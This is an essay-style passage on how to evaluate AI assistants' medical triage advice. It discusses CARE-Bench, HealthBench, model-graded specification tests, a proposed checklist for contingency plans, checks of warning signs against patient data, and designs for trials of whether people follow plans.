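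This would probably count as asking, because its only advice about care depends on signs that the user hasn't reported. If the user answers that it started ten minutes ago when they stood up, and that they haven't fainted or hit their head, the assistant can give a full plan with one default action.

Hua and colleagues didn't show the original reply to any patients, so nobody knows how many would have missed the next step. An easy test would be to show people the reply for thirty seconds and then ask what they would do now.

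### What the four actions leave out

CARE-Bench can show whether a model asks questions when it should, and whether its default action is right for what the patient has said so far. It can't show whether a plan is better than a verdict, because "Stay at home, you're fine" and "stay at home, but ring 999 if you have a seizure" both count as self-care and get the same mark. The test also assumes patients will come back and report each new symptom, but a plan is most useful to patients who won't.

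The cases could support a better test, though. For 246 of the 1,059 stages, the right action comes from a rule the original doctor gave, such as to go to hospital if a certain symptom appeared. Hua and colleagues turned these rules into later stages in which the symptom does appear. A tester could show a model only the first stage, then check whether its reply tells the patient what to do about the symptom in the next one. A reply that gave only a verdict would fail. The tester would have to leave out cases where the doctor said only "if it gets worse", because GPT-5.5 invented the details of how those patients got worse.

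### Does the model know that it should ask?

A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that a fact is missing, or because it notices and gives advice anyway. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. Five models were given 135 stages from CARE-Bench and put a probability on each of the four actions instead of writing a reply. Asking was the right action at 37 stages. GPT Sol, the best of the five, chose it at ten of those, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at none.

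One of the models was Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI designed to give probabilities for a fixed list of options. It chose to ask at only three of the 37 stages. When the researchers asked it separately whether it had enough information to recommend care, it correctly flagged 36 of the 37, but it also wrongly flagged 53 or 54 of the other 98, depending on the format of the question.

So Jev did detect missing facts, but it wasn't very selective, since only 40% of the stages it flagged needed a question. Wording the same question differently changed at least 15 of its 135 decisions. A stricter cut-off, chosen on other cases, gave a better balance, catching 26 of the 37 stages that needed a question and wrongly flagging 15 of the 98 that didn't. An unnecessary question takes only a few seconds to answer, so a developer might accept a fair number of them, but people who get one every time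 may stop answering.

You et al. also used 453 HealthBench conversations about possible emergencies, which the benchmark's doctors had sorted into three groups. In 139 the person needed emergency care, in 134 they didn't, and in 180 it depended on something they hadn't mentioned. For this last group, a correct answer in HealthBench can either ask about the missing fact or give advice that covers the likely possibilities, so a contingency plan can be correct. In CARE-Bench, the only correct response to a missing fact is to ask about it.

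The models correctly classified between 61.7% (GPT Luna) and 85.6% (Jev) of the conditional cases. Jev also classified 61 of the 134 non-emergencies as conditional, which makes its score less impressive. A model that gave advice on that basis would attach emergency warnings to nearly half of the harmless questions. The models only had to choose a category, so the results don't show whether they could have written the advice.

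CARE-Bench's rule is better when the user already knows the missing fact, such as whether they have diabetes, and HealthBench's is better when nobody can know it yet. A good test would score these two kinds of cases separately.

### Marking a model against its specification

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Each conversation tests one of 225 clauses and comes with a brief note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the note and the model's reply, then marks the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median mark is 6 or 7.

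A developer could test the eight-clause draft in the same way, but would need many more conversations per clause. OpenAI averages fewer than three, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view. They also warn that the totals don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it comes up. The highest score, 89%, went to GPT-5 Thinking, which also did the marking. That may be a coincidence, but a developer would do better to use another company's model to do the marking.

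One of the precautions OpenAI's researchers took is worth copying. For each conversation, they wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the marker's verdicts matched those labels when it used the note. For contingency plans, the samples should include long answers full of useless triggers, and one-line verdicts that are appropriate because the question was trivial.

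The precaution matters because automatic marking of medical advice can be unreliable. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two doctors and GPT-5.2 rate two triage tools on 40 emergency cases, using scales from 1 to 6. GPT-5.2 gave higher ratings to the same tool as the doctors did, but its ratings of individual answers had an average correlation with theirs of only about 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order. The correlation was low partly because the doctors gave one tool nearly full marks throughout, so their ratings of it barely varied. Doctors and lay people also disagreed about how well the tools communicated, with correlations close to zero, so doctors shouldn't be the ones to decide whether a plan is clear.

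Markers agree better when they have definite categories. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, two lung doctors agreed closely on safety and triage. They counted safety-netting as complete if the answer named the warning signs, how urgently to act on them, and the limits of self-care. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was complete for 88 of the 100 questions that needed it, Gemini 3.5 Flash's for 79 and Grok 4.1's for 70. These figures are encouraging, but an answer could count as complete without a time limit or a description of what to expect. The models with shorter answers did worse, though brevity may not have been the cause.

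### A proposed checklist

The rest of this section proposes a method that nobody has tried. It begins with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Several resemble items in the tool that researchers used to code GPs' advice. Cox and colleagues used similar headings to code the hospital doctors they studied. The last column shows how often two coders agreed on the item closest to each question, according to *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*.

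| Part | Question for the marker | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of answer | Does the message call for a plan, not a verdict or a question? | – |
| Default action | Do the first two sentences say what to do now, and does the rest fit with that? | – |
| Likelihood | Does the answer say how likely this is to be right? | 80% |
| Expected course | Does it say what should happen, and for how long? | 83% |
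| Triggers | Could the user, or someone with them, observe each one? | 80% |
| Responses | Does each trigger lead to one action and a contact? | 88% |
| Time limit | Is there a date or interval after which to act? | 92% |
| Serious signs | Does the answer include every sign on an agreed list? | – |

These agreement figures are rough because they come from a few dozen pieces of advice at most. The coding tool also leaves out delayed prescriptions and self-treatment advice, both of which can belong in a plan. Its test for specific advice is easier to pass than the one here, because Edwards and colleagues count advice as specific if it either names a new symptom or gives a time frame.

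The first question comes before the others. If someone asks which rice to buy, an answer with three excellent triggers should get no marks.

### Would the triggers work?

A plan could pass every item and still have bad triggers. For common illnesses, a tester can check the triggers against records of what happened to real patients.

Hounkpatin, Stuart and colleagues (2023), in *Post-consultation acute respiratory tract infection recovery*, used the symptom diaries of 9,103 people who had seen a doctor about a cough, sore throat or ear infection. Their figures show how many adults told to "see your GP if you aren't completely better by" a given day would still have symptoms on that day.

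| Time limit | Adults who would reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 74% |
| 2 weeks | 41% |
| 3 weeks | 24% |
| 4 weeks | 16% |

A one-week limit would send three-quarters of adults back to the doctor, most of them recovering normally. Changing what the limit refers to can help as much as changing its length. Only about a fifth of patients with a cough still had moderate or worse symptoms after ten days. A limit of "still this bad in ten days" would therefore catch about as few people as a three-week limit on full recovery, and catch them sooner. It would also pick out people at higher risk, because the odds of going into hospital were about seven times higher in this slower group. (People who ask a chatbot may be less ill than people who see a doctor, so the real figures could be lower.)

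Warning signs, even official ones, need the same check. *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children* (Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues, 2022) examined a list that British doctors use to sort ill children under five into red, amber and green. Of 6,703 children who saw a GP, 17 were admitted to hospital with a serious illness within a week. Ten of the 17 had a red sign, but so did nearly a third of the other children. All 17 had a red or amber sign, but so did 94% of the others.

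If a missed illness is as bad as 100 wasted trips, as assumed earlier, even the red signs would cause too many false alarms, with about 210 needless trips for each illness found. The list may be better than these figures indicate, because the records covered only 64% of its items and lacked some important ones, such as a stiff neck. It is also meant for doctors to apply once, not for parents watching a child overnight. Still, a marker who used the red signs as an answer key could give full marks to a plan that would have missed seven of the 17 children.

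Outside medicine, such records are rarer. For example, nobody has followed 9,000 people whose supervisors were cold to them to see how many were about to be fired. For questions like that, a tester can only check whether a trigger would be more likely if the default action were wrong than if it were right.

### One answer, line by line

Suppose a healthy 35-year-old writes, "I've had a cough for four days. Should I see a doctor?" An assistant replies:

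> You don't need to see a doctor yet. This is probably a virus, and it should clear up by itself. If you cough up blood, ring 111 straight away. Get help if your symptoms become severe. See your GP if you're not completely better in a week.

| Line | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't need to see a doctor yet." | Pass | It puts the default action first. |
| "This is probably a virus" | Pass | It gives a rough likelihood. |
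| "and it should clear up by itself." | Fail | It doesn't say how long that takes. |
| "If you cough up blood, ring 111 straight away." | Pass | The sign is visible and leads to one action and a number. |
| "Get help if your symptoms become severe." | Fail | The user has to decide what "severe" means and whom to ask. |
| "See your GP if you're not completely better in a week." | Half | There is a time limit, but about 74% of adults would reach it. |
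| (Nothing about trouble breathing) | Fail | A serious sign is missing. |

That makes three and a half out of seven, but the last line matters more than the total, because an answer that omits a serious sign should fail however well it does elsewhere. The assistant could fix its answer with a few short changes. It could say that about half of people still have a cough two weeks after seeing a doctor, replace the vague line with "if you're struggling to breathe, ring 999", and change the limit to three weeks.

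### What does the reader remember the next day?

The checklist measures the plan's text, but people also have to be able to follow the plan, either from memory or by looking it up on their phone. Asking them whether they understood isn't enough. In *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, no more than 8% of patients reported poor understanding of any part of their instructions. The paper cites an earlier study at another hospital, which found that 79% of patients had gaps in their knowledge of when to return.

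Mahajan and colleagues used a better method in Delft. They phoned patients a few days later, asked "Which symptoms are a reason for you to revisit a doctor?", and scored each answer from 1 (no understanding) to 4 (complete understanding). A test for AI assistants could ask the same question after one day and add a harder one: "It's two in the morning and you've just been sick. What do you do?" Half of the readers should be able to look at the chat while they answer, to show how much a written plan makes up for poor memory.

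About half of the Delft patients who had a normal discharge could still repeat all the reasons to return. A test that could detect an improvement from 50% to 60% would need about 385 readers for each version of an answer, by the sample-size formula from the discussion of trials. A developer could recruit that many in a day or two.

### A trial of verdict, hedge and plan

Researchers still need to test whether people act on contingency plans. A trial that told real patients only "you're fine" would be unethical, so the first one should ask volunteers to imagine they have bumped their heads.

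Each volunteer would get the verdict, the hedge or the plan at random. Over the next 24 hours, they would receive texts describing simulated symptoms, such as "You have a mild headache" or "You've just been sick." Some texts would arrive at inconvenient times. After each one, they would choose between carrying on, ringing 111, going to A&E and ringing 999. In half the scenarios the volunteer would have a slow bleed, and in the other half a harmless bump. Bleeds are far rarer after real bumps, but the researchers can correct for that afterwards, and the even split means they don't need to recruit tens of thousands of people.

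The main outcome would be the share of people with a bleed who chose the right care within an hour of the first trigger. The second outcome would be the share of people with a harmless bump who went to hospital.

Comparing three answers in pairs takes three tests, which makes a false positive more likely, so the trial should use a stricter significance threshold. This raises the 7.85 in the formula to about 10.5. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, the trial would need about 513 people with a bleed for each answer. An equal number of harmless cases brings the total to roughly 3,100 volunteers, or 3,600 if 15% drop out, as in Delft. This would also be enough to detect a rise in needless trips from 10% to 17%.

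The trial would measure follow-through to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to compare with the 66% that the plan in the illness example needs. But tapping "go to A&E" is much easier than going, and participants won't be confused by an imaginary bleed as they might be by a real one. If fewer than 66% follow the plan even in these easier conditions, it is probably worse than "go now", but if more do, real follow-through could still be too low.

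Testing the same thing on real illnesses would be far harder. Clark and colleagues matched nearly 99% of the children in their study to hospital records, so researchers can find out who became seriously ill, but only about one child in 400 did. At that rate, finding 513 seriously ill people for each answer would take about 200,000 users per group.

A trial with real users is much more practical for testing a time limit, which is the part of a plan with the least evidence behind it. Adults who asked about a new cough would all be given the same list of emergency signs. One group would also be told that the cough should clear up by itself, another that they might want to see a doctor if concerned, and the third that they should ring the GP on a named date three weeks away. The trial would measure whether people who were still ill on that date had contacted a GP by a few days later. If about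 24% were still ill, it would need roughly 7,700 people, allowing for dropouts. It would show whether people act on a date, but not whether doing so makes them healthier.
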